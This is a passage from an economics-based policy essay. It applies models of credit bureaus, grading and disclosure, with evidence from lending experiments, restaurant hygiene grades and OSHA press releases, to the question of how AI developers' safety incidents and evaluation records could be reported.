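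The disciplinary effect can also be too strong. Suppose the marginal cost of effort were lower, at 14.5p, so that the efficient level of p was about 0.97. If only defaults are reported, one possible outcome is that p is 1. Able entrepreneurs then never fail, so banks take any default as proof of inability and would charge 7 after a default instead of 1. To avoid that charge, able entrepreneurs raise p from 0.97 to 1, even though the extra effort costs more than it earns.

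Padilla and Pagano propose to correct this by "fine-tuning" what the banks share. A credit bureau would report all defaults but also reveal the ability of some able entrepreneurs, chosen at random. Each able entrepreneur would then have some chance that other banks will overlook a default. In the cheaper-effort case, revealing about 60% of them allows an outcome at the efficient 0.97. Their formula ignores that banks might become more suspicious of defaulters whose ability the bureau does not reveal, but these defaulters already pay the maximum rate here, so the answer doesn't change.

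Fine-tuning can only weaken the penalty, which doesn't help when effort is already too low. In the original example, the disciplinary effect would have to offset all of T to make 0.70 an equilibrium. At that level, T is about 3.21, but the disciplinary effect is only 0.83 even if the bureau reveals nobody's ability. The marginal gain is therefore 14 − 3.21 + 0.83, or about 11.6, which is below the marginal cost of 14, so entrepreneurs would reduce their effort.

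### When sharing everything does raise effort

Two years before the working paper, the same economists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Padilla and Pagano (1997), in *Endogenous Communication among Lenders and Entrepreneurial Incentives*, considered banks that know more about their own customers than any rival, from the first loan onwards. With this advantage, banks aren't forced by competition to pass their later profits back to borrowers through cheap first loans. Borrowers expect their bank to take much of what they earn, so they make less effort.

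The banks can solve this by committing to share what they know about their customers' ability. Rivals can then make good offers to able borrowers, which lowers future interest rates. Because borrowers will keep more of what they earn, they work harder and default less. The banks lose some future profit, but if they keep some of their initial advantage, their current profit rises because more borrowers repay. Sharing can therefore be worthwhile even for a bank that wants to keep its customers.

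In the 1997 model, sharing information about borrowers' ability lowers the total they pay. In the later model, it only moves payments from one loan to the other, because competition has already eliminated the banks' profits. *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing*, a review by Jappelli and Pagano (2005), describes a third possibility, from a model by Gehrig and Stenbacka. In that model, customers find it costly to switch banks, and the prospect of later profits makes banks compete harder for new customers. Sharing removes that prospect and so weakens competition.

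Suppose one insurer has studied an AI developer's safety work closely and no other insurer has. The others would quote a high premium, so the current insurer could charge almost as much, and the developer would gain little from additional care. Giving every insurer the full record would strengthen the developer's incentive to take care. But if insurers already give up their profits competing for new customers, sharing the full record might only protect a developer with a good reputation from the consequences of an incident.

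### What must hold for AI developers

To apply the later model to AI, replace the entrepreneur with a developer, default with a serious incident, and ability with how competent and well run the developer is. Incident-only sharing then resembles a list of defaulters. It will discipline developers only if all of the following hold:

- Before a developer decides how much to spend on safety, it expects others to learn of its serious incidents.
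- Incidents come to light with the developer's name attached.
- People who control something the developer needs offer it worse terms after an incident.
- Those people are unsure how careful the developer is, and careless developers have more incidents than careful ones.
- The developer can improve its record more cheaply by preventing incidents than by hiding them.

A credit bureau meets most of these conditions by design. AI developers' current arrangements meet few of them.

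### Somebody has to impose the penalty

In the model, the rival banks that learn of a default also set the interest rate on the borrower's next loan. Rival AI developers can't penalize each other this way, so an exchange like the Frontier Model Forum's probably does very little to discipline them. Any penalty would have to come from customers, insurers, investors or regulators.

A regulator can impose one even if the report stays confidential, but the others need to know whose model failed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggested letting agencies pass anonymised findings from incident reports to other developers who could benefit. That would help them repair their models, but it would create no more market discipline than not sharing at all.

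It is uncertain how customers would respond to a named developer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which customers penalise the provider responsible for an incident, twice as heavily if the incident occurred in their own sector. An incident loses half its weight in about two rounds. These are assumptions of the simulation, so its results are not evidence that real customers behave this way. Tsoy assumes that the provider suffers no direct damage to its reputation, because it doesn't fully control how other firms train and deploy its model.

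The length of the penalty also affects what developers do after an incident. Jappelli and Pagano warn that a permanent blacklist gives defaulters little reason to repay old debts, since repaying will not restore their reputation. A list that removes defaults very quickly does little to discipline borrowers. *Soft Collateral, Bank Lending, and the Optimal Credit Registry* derives a similar balance: if there is enough money to lend, exclusion after default should be as lenient as possible while still giving borrowers a reason to repay. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would gain less from fixing a fault if its customers never forgave it.

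Insurers are perhaps the closest equivalent to banks, because they lose money when a client they misjudged causes harm they must cover. Customers may have less reason to react to reported incidents. A bank treats a borrower's default as a sign that it could lose money by lending to that borrower, but a company that uses an AI model to draft contracts may lose nothing when the same model helps someone attack a hospital. The company might keep buying the model even if it found the incident appalling.

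*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points to the same split between the people AI incidents harm and the companies that can prevent them. It also cites evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to report safety records in financial filings, even though most people reading those filings were not the miners at risk. This suggests disclosure could lead investors to discipline an AI developer over harm to strangers, although catastrophic AI incidents are rare and hard to count, unlike mining injuries.

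Harm to third parties also raises the efficient level of effort. Padilla and Pagano's efficient level counts only the income from the projects and the cost of effort. Suppose that each failed project in the worked example also caused bystanders a loss of 2. Avoiding failure in both projects would then be worth 18 instead of 14, and the efficient p would rise from 0.70 to 0.90. Entrepreneurs who ignored the bystanders would still choose 0.50 when lenders share only defaults. Too much effort is therefore less of a concern for dangerous AI systems than for loans, and a disciplinary effect as large as the one in the example would leave most of the shortfall in effort.

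### Developers report on themselves

Banks report on their borrowers, so a borrower can't delete its own default, but AI developers mostly decide what to report about themselves. Banks and developers are therefore tempted to misreport in opposite directions. In Padilla and Pagano's model, a bank would like to make its good customers look bad so that rivals don't try to win them. A borrower harmed by this has a reason to complain and can ask a court or the credit bureau to check the file. A developer would like to look better than it is, and the outsiders harmed by this may never discover it.

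Even a few firms that hide their failures can weaken other firms' incentive to invest in quality. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, models a long-lived firm that sells to a series of customers. The firm may be honest, in which case it always supplies high quality and never erases its records, or opportunistic, in which case it chooses its quality and can easily erase records. Pei shows that a small chance of facing an opportunistic firm can wipe out almost all the return from building a reputation. Customers can't be sure that a clean record reflects good work, so they won't pay much for it, and firms therefore expect to gain less from investing in quality.

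Fear of liability gives AI developers one motive to keep failures quiet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that companies and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers to limit liability after an incident, and that they suppress the findings of investigations because these could become evidence of negligence. The paper reports signs of this in cyber insurance and expects the same with AI. A stronger penalty for reported incidents can therefore increase spending on safety, on concealment, or on both.

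A developer may also miss incidents without trying to hide them. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents it later disclosed, and that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. If developers report only what they detect, a developer that monitors its models closely can end up with a worse public record than one that doesn't.

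Credit bureaus offer a partial remedy. Lenders that supply late or false data can face fines or lose access to other lenders' records, according to Jappelli and Pagano. An exchange among AI developers could likewise exclude members that hide incidents. The threat of exclusion would deter hiding only if the shared information was valuable and someone outside the company could find out what it had hidden. Independent testers could sometimes do so. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a case in which AI providers narrowed the error gaps in their systems after an independent audit, whose record they didn't control, made those gaps public.

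### An incident has to be informative

In the worked example, 20% of entrepreneurs are unable, so a default raises substantial doubt about the borrower's ability. If only 5% were unable and p stayed at 0.50, about 90% of defaulters would be able. A rival bank would charge them 2.21 instead of 3, compared with 2 for those who repaid, so most of the penalty for defaulting would disappear. Similarly, if everyone already considers an AI developer careful, customers may dismiss an incident as bad luck, and the prospect of being reported will do little to change the developer's spending on safety.

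A long track record can produce the same problem. Padilla and Pagano mention two earlier models in which everyone can see defaults over many periods. The incentive to protect a reputation gradually strengthens in Diamond's model (1989), but in Vercammen's (1995) it fades as credit histories grow longer, because lenders have already learned what kind of borrower they are dealing with. Vercammen concluded that governments should stop credit bureaus from releasing old information.

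A clean record is weaker evidence about an AI developer than about a borrower. Every loan ends in repayment or default, and in the model a single repayment proves the borrower's ability. Serious AI incidents are rare, so even a careless developer may go years without one. Suppose 80% of developers are careful, and a careful developer has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year, while a careless one has a 20% chance. After an incident, the probability that the developer is careful falls from 80% to 67%. After a year without one, it rises only to 82%.

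The reward for a clean year would therefore be small, and careful developers would still sometimes be penalized. Becoming careful would reduce the chance of a penalty by only 10 percentage points. The penalty would have to be large to affect spending much, or the rule would have to cover more common events, such as near misses.

### Full records can reveal effort as well as ability

In Padilla and Pagano's model, banks that share all their information reveal which entrepreneurs are able, but they have no record of how hard anyone tried. Everyone can infer the effort of able entrepreneurs, because they all choose the same level, but nobody can reward an individual who tries harder. Full sharing therefore does not change effort.

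An AI developer's evaluation record contains some direct evidence of effort. In the pathogen example, it would show the 400 attacks and the delay the developer accepted to make repairs. An insurer that could check this might lower the premium. In the worked example, banks that could see effort and price each loan accordingly would bring p to 0.70, compared with 0.50 from sharing defaults. If insurers could do the same, sharing full records could produce more effort than sharing only incidents, the reverse of Padilla and Pagano's ranking.

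This requires an audience that can interpret the record. Someone who can't tell 400 serious attacks from 400 easy ones may conclude only that the developer is generally competent, and then forgive its next incident more readily. The ranking therefore depends on whether full records help outsiders reward particular safety work or only reassure them about the company.

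## What credit reporting shows in practice

Padilla and Pagano predict that borrowers try hardest to repay when banks share only defaults. Lenders have exchanged records for well over a century, and economists have measured how repayment changed when they did. Borrowers do seem to repay more reliably when they expect other lenders to learn whether they did. Which records lenders should share is much less clear, because nobody appears to have compared how hard similar borrowers try when lenders share only defaults and when they share full files.

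### How lenders pool their records

Lenders choose whether to join a private credit bureau, and members can buy a report on anyone who applies to them for a loan. In the late 1990s a basic report cost about $1 in the United States and $2 in Italy, according to *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* (Jappelli and Pagano, 2000). A public registry does a similar job, but the law requires lenders to report to it, and the central bank usually runs it. The registry typically shows lenders each borrower's total debt without details of individual loans, and the rules often exempt loans below a certain size. In 1998 that threshold was about $1.7 million in Germany and $223 for households in Belgium.

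Even compulsory reporting can miss many lenders. In China in 2017, banks and other regulated lenders had to report to the central bank's registry, but unregulated online lenders had no access to it. The registry covered only about 40% of adults, according to Liao, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*

Negative data consist of defaults, arrears (overdue payments), court judgments and bankruptcies. Positive data show what a person owes, how much credit they have available and which payments they made on time. A system that includes both is called full-file reporting. Turner and Varghese (2007) report in *Economic Fairness Through Smarter Lending* that negative-only systems usually record a late payment after 60 or 90 days, while full-file systems record it after 30 days, and sometimes after 15. A country that switches to full-file reporting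 therefore tends to make two changes at once. Lenders see more favorable information about borrowers, and they also see shorter payment delays. Padilla and Pagano's model includes only the added favorable information.

Credit bureaus operated in 30 of the countries that Jappelli and Pagano surveyed in the 1990s, according to figures that Padilla and Pagano cite. All 30 pooled negative data, and 18 also pooled positive data. Negative data may be shared more widely because an outsider can check a missed payment more easily than a bank's opinion of its customer, so lenders find it easier to hold one another to a promise to share defaults. Privacy law also mattered, since Finland and Australia banned sharing positive data at the time.

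The share of economies with an institution offering comprehensive consumer credit information rose from 67% in 2005 to 88% in 2019, according to World Bank figures that Liao and colleagues cite. These figures don't show how many systems still exclude positive data.

Privacy laws commonly give borrowers the right to see their files and correct mistakes. Jappelli and Pagano reproduce a specimen Australian report that lists three defaults, a court judgment and a failed company. A note underneath warns that the borrower may have since paid the debts or may dispute them, and tells the reader to check with the creditors. An AI incident database could carry a similar note while a developer and an outside investigator disagree about what happened.

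A bureau can also protect its existing members from competition. Jappelli and Pagano's 2005 review describes how Mexico's bank association set up a credit bureau, and how two later attempts to start a rival failed because the banks would not supply the data. A new lender that can't join such a bureau has to assess applicants with less information than its competitors. An incident exchange open only to the largest AI developers could disadvantage newcomers in the same way.

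### Repayment after lenders start sharing

Jappelli and Pagano (2002) compared credit risk in 35 countries in the mid-1990s and found that it was lower where lenders shared information, even after they allowed for economic growth, the rule of law and creditors' rights. They measured risk on a scale from 0 to 50, on which the average country scored 7.8. They estimated that a score 3 points lower corresponds to a non-performing loan rate about 1 percentage point lower, compared with an average rate of 4.7%. The Banque de France's foundation and Italian public research bodies supported the work.

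The scale is a weak measure of default because it comes from a survey of international bankers, who also rated the risk of exchange controls and of governments seizing private investments. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because lenders have more reason to set up a bureau where credit is already plentiful.

Better evidence comes from US firms that lease or borrow to buy equipment such as trucks and copiers. PayNet, a private credit bureau, opened in 2001, and lenders joined it at different times over the following decade. *The Effect of Borrower Information Sharing on Delinquencies* (Sutherland, 2015) followed 20,000 borrowers and 218 lenders. It compared each borrower's payments to the same lender before and after that lender joined, so a change of clientele alone cannot explain the result.

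Payments were on average 6.3 days late in the two years before a lender joined, and the average delay was about 18% shorter in the two years afterwards. The share of borrowers who had been more than 90 days late fell by 1.2 percentage points from 5.2%, and the share who had been up to 30 days late fell by 11.3 points from 42%. These lenders shared complete contract histories, so the improvement happened under nearly full-record sharing. An industry foundation published the study, and PayNet supplied the data.

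Doblas-Madrid and Minetti (2013) used an earlier version of the same database and also found fewer late payments and defaults, particularly among firms that were hard for lenders to assess (as reported in Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2016, *Information Sharing and Lender Specialization*).

These studies don't show that borrowers tried harder. A lender that joins PayNet may also chase late payments more promptly or write different contracts, and some borrowers may not have known that their lender had joined. Sutherland found larger improvements among firms with more than $250,000 of contracts, and suggests that these firms were more likely to know. But lenders may also have watched these firms more closely.

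Lenders changed their own behaviour. In the year after joining PayNet, the average lender expanded into 1.5 more states and 2.8 more industries, and late payments across its whole portfolio fell. Liberti and colleagues read the fall as a sign of better screening and monitoring. Some of the benefit of sharing therefore came from lenders making better choices, which would reduce defaults even if borrowers made no extra effort.

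### Trying harder, or choosing better borrowers

To isolate the effect of borrowers' effort, researchers have to change what borrowers expect while holding constant what lenders know. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2010) came close to this in Guatemala, where a microfinance lender began using a credit bureau branch by branch without telling its clients. A year later, the researchers ran a course that explained the bureau to randomly chosen clients. The lender benefited from using the bureau, and benefited more once clients understood how it worked.

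Liao and colleagues ran two experiments in 2017 with Quant Group, a Chinese online lending platform. All the loans came from one lender that already reported to the central bank's registry, but many first-time borrowers probably didn't know this. Since the lender had approved everyone before the experiments began, it couldn't use the warnings to choose safer borrowers.

The first experiment covered 1,464 people who had already accepted a loan, typically about 3,000 yuan for three months at 6.8% interest a month. Everyone received a text message confirming the transfer. For 332 of them, chosen at random, the message added that the lender would report their repayment or default to the registry. Their default rate was 7 percentage points lower, a large effect given an overall rate of about 11.4%. The warning couldn't have discouraged riskier people from borrowing, because they had already taken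 the money.

In the second experiment, 1,189 of 2,631 approved applicants received the warning before they decided whether to borrow. Their default rate was 3.7 percentage points lower than the others'. Both extra effort to repay and a change in who accepted the loan could have contributed to the difference. The researchers judged the effects similar in the two experiments and concluded that the change in borrowers mattered little. One of the researchers worked for Quant Group, which benefits when customers repay, but random assignment makes the comparison more trustworthy than a before-and-after study.

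The warning also raised the share of people who took the loan by 4.1 percentage points, from about 74% among those who received no warning. If people had only feared a bad mark, fewer should have accepted. Liao and colleagues think that borrowers also wanted a good record, which could get them cheaper credit elsewhere. New borrowers can't build a good record on a list of defaulters, because someone who repays looks the same on it as someone who has never borrowed. The experiments therefore support the idea that reporting raises effort, but they can't separate fear of a recorded default from the value of a recorded repayment.

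Reporting may matter less when the two sides expect to deal with each other again. In *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, Brown and Zehnder (2007) set up a laboratory credit market in which nobody could force borrowers to repay. When borrowers and lenders dealt with each other only once, sharing information raised repayment substantially, because borrowers expected a good record to get them more credit. When they could deal with each other repeatedly, the effect was negligible, because wanting to keep their own lender's trust already gave borrowers a reason to repay.

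### Whether defaults alone work better than full files

The cross-country study comes nearest to comparing the two kinds of system. Jappelli and Pagano sorted countries by what lenders shared before 1994:

| | No sharing | Negative data only | Negative and positive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average credit risk, from 0 to 50 | 15.2 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Estimated change from no sharing, after adjustment for economic and legal differences | – | 3.1 to 4.5 points lower | 2.2 to 3.0 points lower |

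The estimates favour negative data alone, as Padilla and Pagano would predict. But the gap is smaller than the margin of error on either estimate, and Jappelli and Pagano don't report a test of whether it could be due to chance. The comparison is also between different countries. Denmark, Finland and Norway were in the negative-only group, and their well-run legal systems give people other reasons to pay their debts. I put very little weight on this result.

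A list of failures alone can sustain a large credit market. Brazilian shops have long accepted postdated cheques, which work as short loans because the shop can't cash them until later. Jappelli and Pagano describe a study from 2001 in which this market was roughly as large as all household credit. Lenders had no collateral, guarantees or legal sanctions, and relied on a blacklist of people whose cheques had bounced. Companies that bought the cheques charged much lower interest than credit card companies. This is good evidence that a blacklist can discipline borrowers, but nobody could observe how the same borrowers would have behaved if the list had included more information.

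Argentina's credit registry is a rare case of one that moved from something like negative-only sharing to much fuller records. Banks rated each borrower from 1, the safest, to 5. Until 1998, the registry shared the file of a borrower who owed less than $200,000 with other banks only if some bank had rated that borrower 3 or worse in the previous two years. The central bank then switched from magnetic tapes to cheaper CD-ROMs and opened nearly all the files, which added about 540,000 firms and individuals.

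*Public Information and Coordination* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2009) compared firms that owed slightly less than $200,000, whose files were newly opened, with firms that owed slightly more, whose files were already open. Defaults rose among the newly exposed firms, and their debt fell permanently by about 8%. Padilla and Pagano predict changes in the same direction from fuller sharing, but the cause here seems to have been different.

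The central bank announced the change in April, but other banks' data didn't arrive until about July. During those three months, banks that had privately given a firm a poor rating cut their lending to it by 15%. They had learned nothing new about the firm, but they expected other banks to withdraw after seeing the poor rating and wanted to withdraw first. There was no such cut for firms with only one lender. Defaults therefore rose because lenders pulled back, and there is no sign that borrowers became less careful. The reform also revealed milder doubts that the old rule had kept private, so it added bad news as well as good.

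Turner and Varghese make a strong case that full files help lenders choose borrowers. They review simulations in which researchers deleted the positive data from real full-file records and checked how much worse a scoring model became at predicting defaults. With the full files, lenders could accept about another 10% of the applicant pool while keeping the default rate at 3% or 4%. If they lent to the same number of people, the default rate often fell by more than 0.8 percentage points.

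However, these simulations delete records of people who had already made their payments under full-file reporting. They hold fixed the behaviour that Padilla and Pagano want to explain, so they can't show whether borrowers would have tried harder if lenders had shared only defaults. Experian, a large credit bureau, supported Turner and Varghese's review, which recommended that Brazil collect more positive data. Turner and Varghese say the support didn't depend on their findings.

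### When records disappear or banks alter them

Most credit systems eventually delete records of missed payments. Belgium's registry removed arrears one year after the borrower paid them and defaults two years after repayment, and it kept no record longer than ten years. Danish bureaus could use at most five years of data, and US law set a limit of seven years for most adverse information, according to Jappelli and Pagano. Belgian borrowers could therefore clear their records sooner by repaying, and an AI incident registry could likewise remove an incident sooner if independent testers confirmed the fix.

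Removing bankruptcies from credit reports hurts lenders because it hides a risk that remains. Musto (2004) studied Americans whose bankruptcies disappeared from their credit reports after ten years. Their credit scores and card limits rose quickly, but they later became more likely to default than if lenders had still known about the bankruptcy.

Lenders can also distort a record before they share it. Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess (2017) found that banks changed their borrowers' ratings shortly before they had to reveal those ratings to competitors. They marked down good customers they wanted to keep. They also marked up weak customers who had other lenders, because a poor rating could have made those lenders rush to withdraw credit, as happened in Argentina.

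PayNet reduces this risk by using software to collect raw contract records directly from each lender's computer system. New members must pass an audit to check that they are sharing everything. PayNet then calculates its own credit scores, so members cannot submit flattering ones. These steps make joining slow, and Liberti and colleagues report that it took six months on average. For AI developers, an equivalent body would collect test transcripts and monitoring logs and produce its own grade from them. It could hold full records even if it published much less.

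### Applying the evidence to AI developers

The credit studies support the part of the argument for sharing AI incidents that says people change their behaviour when they expect a failure to affect how others treat them later. We can't infer from them how large the effect would be for developers. Researchers observed well over 100 defaults within months in the first Chinese experiment, but there are a handful of leading AI developers, and their serious incidents are rare.

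Suppose each of six developers has a 10% chance of a serious incident in any year, and a new sharing rule halves that chance. Over ten years, the expected number of incidents would fall from six to three. But even if the rule had no effect, there would be about a one in seven chance of three or fewer incidents. Ten years of data from the whole industry might therefore not show whether a rule had halved the risk. Near misses would provide more data if developers defined and detected them in the same way. Lenders have a much easier task because a payment 30 days late means much the same thing at every bank.

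Shared incident reports could tell even a long-standing customer of an AI developer something new. A bank always knows when its own customer fails to pay, but a company that buys an AI model may never learn of the harm the model does to others. I therefore don't think the comparison with credit reporting is that close. Brown and Zehnder's result still raises the possibility that shared reports add little, because large companies often buy from the same developer for years and might already have enough influence over it.

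Repayment is also an imperfect measure of effort. A borrower who learns that one lender reports defaults might pay that lender first and fall behind on a debt that isn't reported. Liao and colleagues' default rates cover only the loans in their experiments, so they wouldn't show this. A developer could likewise improve its incident record by moving staff from risks it doesn't have to report to ones it does.

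## Grades, thresholds and full records

A safety test produces a long record that someone can reduce to a single mark, such as a pass. Under some conditions, publishing only the mark gives a developer more reason to invest in safety than publishing the whole record would. The credit studies can't show when this happens, but theories of grading suggest what those conditions might be, and there is some evidence from restaurants, workplaces and medical devices.

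### What a pass mark does to effort

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's score on a safety test equals its effort plus noise, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and +5 points. If customers see the score and pay 0.6 for each point, every unit of effort earns the developer 0.6. Suppose instead that customers see only whether the developer passed, and a pass earns it 10. If the developer's effort puts it within 5 points of the pass mark, one more unit raises its chance of passing by 10 percentage points and so earns 1.0. If its effort puts it further away, one more unit earns nothing, because the noise can't change the result.

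Whether a pass mark or a score produces more effort overall depends on the cost of effort. At 0.8 per unit, no developer works to raise its score, but a developer would put in up to 12.5 units to turn a certain failure into a certain pass. Any developer that starts no more than 7.5 points below the mark therefore climbs to 5 points above it and stops. At 0.5 per unit, scores produce more effort because every developer keeps improving for as long as the cost stays that low. A pass mark still gives developers no reason to go beyond 5 points above it, and those that start more than 15 points below it have no reason to try.

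Using several grades spreads the incentive across developers. If the marks are 10 points apart and each step up is worth 6, every developer is within 5 points of a mark, and a unit of effort earns 0.6 wherever the developer stands, the same as with full scores. If the test were more precise, with noise of only ±1, a unit would earn 3 within a point of a mark and nothing elsewhere, so developers between marks would have little reason to make small improvements.

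The value of a pass is an assumption here. Customers won't pay much for a pass that every developer gets, and a threshold that no developer can reach has no effect.

### When developers care about their rank

In *Grading Exams* (2010), the economists Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos consider students who care mainly about their class rank. They find that broad grades often motivate such students better than exact marks do. If abilities differ widely, the best fixed scale is always coarse.

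Suppose a strong developer scores between 80 and 100 if it works hard, with every score equally likely, and between 70 and 80 if it doesn't. A weaker rival scores between 50 and 70 if it works hard and below 50 if it doesn't. If the public sees exact scores, the strong developer ranks first whatever either of them does, so neither will work harder to improve its rank.

Now suppose the scale gives an A for 90 or more, a B for 50 to 89 and a C below 50. When both developers work hard, the strong one gets an A half the time and ties with its rival on a B the other half. The strong developer would always tie if it slackened, while the rival would get a C and always come second if it did. Both now have something to gain from effort, because the strong developer can miss the top grade. Dubey and Geanakoplos likewise find that the best scale gives fewer As than there are top students.

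This argument for coarse grades holds only if developers care about rank. It may apply to companies competing to be known as the safest, or bidding for a contract that only one can win. It applies poorly to insurance, because an insurer should base a developer's premiums on the losses it expects from that developer, regardless of its rank.

### When developers work for a reputation

Holmström, who also wrote the analysis of teams described earlier, developed a theory of what economists call career concerns. People work hard today because good results will persuade others that they are able, and so raise their future pay. Rodina (2017), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, gives a simple version. A result equals ability plus effort, and the audience sees it with some noise. It then pays for the ability it believes it has found. With bell-shaped uncertainty, effort rises until

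marginal cost of effort = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise).

If the variances of ability and noise are both 1, the developer works until another unit of effort costs 0.5. Tripling the variance of noise lowers that cost to 0.25, while tripling the variance of ability instead raises it to 0.75. If the audience already knows the developer's ability, the right-hand side is zero and the developer has no reason to work to impress them.

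In this model, more detail therefore strengthens the incentive if it is about results and weakens it if it is about ability. A full evaluation record contains both kinds of detail, since it shows exactly how the AI model performed, how skilled the testers are and how well the company runs its tests.

Outside this simple case, revealing more detail about results can reduce effort. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) concluded that better information may either increase or reduce the incentive to work. Rodina found that revealing results in full produces the most effort if three conditions hold: effort improves results, good results indicate ability, and effort makes results more informative about ability. A hard task meets the last condition if everyone who slacks fails and, among those who work, only the able succeed. A routine task may not,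 because if everyone who works succeeds, their results don't show who is able.

By this reasoning, exact results suit a difficult test, such as defending a model against expert attackers, and do less for a checklist that any diligent team can complete. Rodina also constructs a case in which exact results lead to low effort, but giving each good result a 50% chance of being recorded as bad sustains moderate effort. The random errors help because moderate effort is unstable under exact results in this case. If the audience expects moderate effort, it rewards a good result so generously that the worker would try even harder. If it expects high effort, it rewards a good result too little to make that effort worthwhile.

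### Why blending can work better than rounding

Hörner and Lambert (2020), in *Motivational Ratings*, ask which rating would make someone with career concerns work hardest. In one of their examples, a rater observes two noisy signals, one of effort and one of ability. If the rater publishes both, the audience looks only at the ability signal, because it will be paying for ability in future, and effort falls to zero. If the rater combines them into one number, the audience can't tell how much of a high score came from effort, so effort raises its opinion of the person's ability.

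The table applies their formula to a case where ability has a variance of 3, each signal's noise has a variance of 1, and the future counts as much as the present.

| What the rater publishes | Effort |
|---|---|
| Both signals, separately | 0 |
| Either signal alone | 0 |
| The average of the two | 0.60 |
| A blend with two-thirds of the weight on the effort signal | 0.75 |
| The same blend, with enough added noise to double its variance | 0.375 |
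| Efficient level, for comparison | 1 |

The best rating in this example is a precise summary. Hörner and Lambert prove that no rating produces more effort than a weighted score in their general model, which assumes bell-shaped uncertainty and effort that doesn't depend on past results. Combining different kinds of evidence helps, but rounding the score to an A or a B cannot increase effort further. Dubey and Geanakoplos reach a different conclusion about rounding because the students in their model want to outrank one another, whereas Hörner and Lambert's workers want others to think well of their ability.

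Whether a blended score or a full record would motivate an AI developer more depends on what the audience needs from the developer. A hospital that licenses the tested model benefits from the effort the developer has already put into it, and so does an insurer that covers this year's accidents. Both should offer the developer better terms when the full record proves that effort. An investor interested in the models of the next five years will discount that effort and judge the company's underlying competence. With that audience, a blended score would give the developer more reason to work.

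Old results complicate the design of a rating because counting past success against an impatient worker can motivate him, as Hörner and Lambert show. Old results mostly reveal ability, so subtracting them leaves a number that depends more on recent effort. If the worker values each period half as much as the one before, subtracting old results becomes worthwhile once the variance of ability is more than three times the variance of the noise. A rating of how far a developer has improved on its previous model would work in a similar way, although a developer that expected such a rating might hold back improvements for the next release.

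### Who grades, and who agrees to a grade

A finer scale may add nothing if the grader can't prove what it saw. *Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations* (Castro-Pires, 2023) studies a manager who privately observes a signal of a worker's effort and reports on it to the employer. In this model, the employer does no better with a long rating scale than with two grades. Outsiders are in much the same position as that employer when a developer rates its own safety work without releasing evidence. Transcripts that outsiders can check would remove the problem, and this argument for a short scale would no longer apply.

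Coarse grades may attract more developers to voluntary testing. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, show that middling applicants are more willing to seek certification if the certifier publishes only a pass, not the exact score. The public can end up better informed, because the information gained from extra applicants outweighs the detail lost.

Suppose, with made-up numbers again, that developers' true safety is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that seeking certification costs each of them as much as losing 40 points of reputation. If certification reports exact scores, only developers above 80 apply. The public assumes that the rest average 40, so a developer at 80 gains just enough to cover the cost. If certification reports only whether a developer reached a pass mark of 50, the public assumes 75 for those who pass and 25 for everyone else. A pass is then worth 50 points,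 which is more than the cost, so every developer above the mark applies. The public's typical error in judging a developer's safety is about 14 points with the pass mark, compared with about 21 with exact scores.

A law that made testing compulsory would remove this advantage. The advantage also matters mainly for informing the public, since Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument is about who applies, and developers already safe enough to pass need not invest more.

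### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade card, although some cities in the county made the cards compulsory later. An inspection score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that scores rose and that customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C.

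Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California between 1995 and 1999, and attributed a fall of about 20% to the grades. They found no sign that the fall came from customers moving to cleaner restaurants, so they concluded that kitchens had improved.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader challenged the health result. They used more hospital data and added data on illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness there was likely to fall anyway. They found the same apparent benefit in other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

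This is a serious objection, and the 20% figure is no longer good evidence that grades prevent illness. Scores did rise, but they clustered at 90, just inside the A band. Restaurants may have worked to reach that line, or inspectors may have been reluctant to leave them one point short. The study also compares grades with a system in which customers rarely saw any inspection result, so it can't show whether posting the full inspection report would have done more.

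### Press releases about serious violations

Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), a study of US workplaces, comes closest to testing what happens when the public hears mainly about serious cases. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers who broke safety rules, generally only when the proposed penalty exceeded a threshold, usually $40,000. Employers just above the threshold had committed much the same violations as those just below it, but only those above it got a press release. Johnson used this difference to measure how other employers reacted to the publicity.

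After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres had about 73% fewer violations at their own inspections, and other workplaces also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. This evidence is much stronger than the hospital figures, because the threshold created two similar groups and the improvement appeared in injuries as well as in inspectors' findings.

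The result supports a disciplinary effect, since these employers acted before anyone had exposed them. They may also have been reacting to the reminder that OSHA imposes large fines. Johnson's evidence suggests that they mainly feared a costly response from their workers. Researchers might likewise be a more important audience than customers for AI developers, if a reported failure makes these scarce workers harder to hire or keep.

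OSHA already put its inspection results in a public, searchable online database, and its press releases drew attention to a few of them. Johnson's study therefore doesn't show that publicising serious cases works better than releasing everything. An AI regulator could likewise keep detailed files open to specialists and announce the worst cases by name. Its threshold for announcements would have to be low enough that developers sometimes cross it. OSHA issued press releases often enough for employers to take the threat seriously, but most AI incidents so far would fall below California's threshold.

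### Summaries that hid medical-device failures

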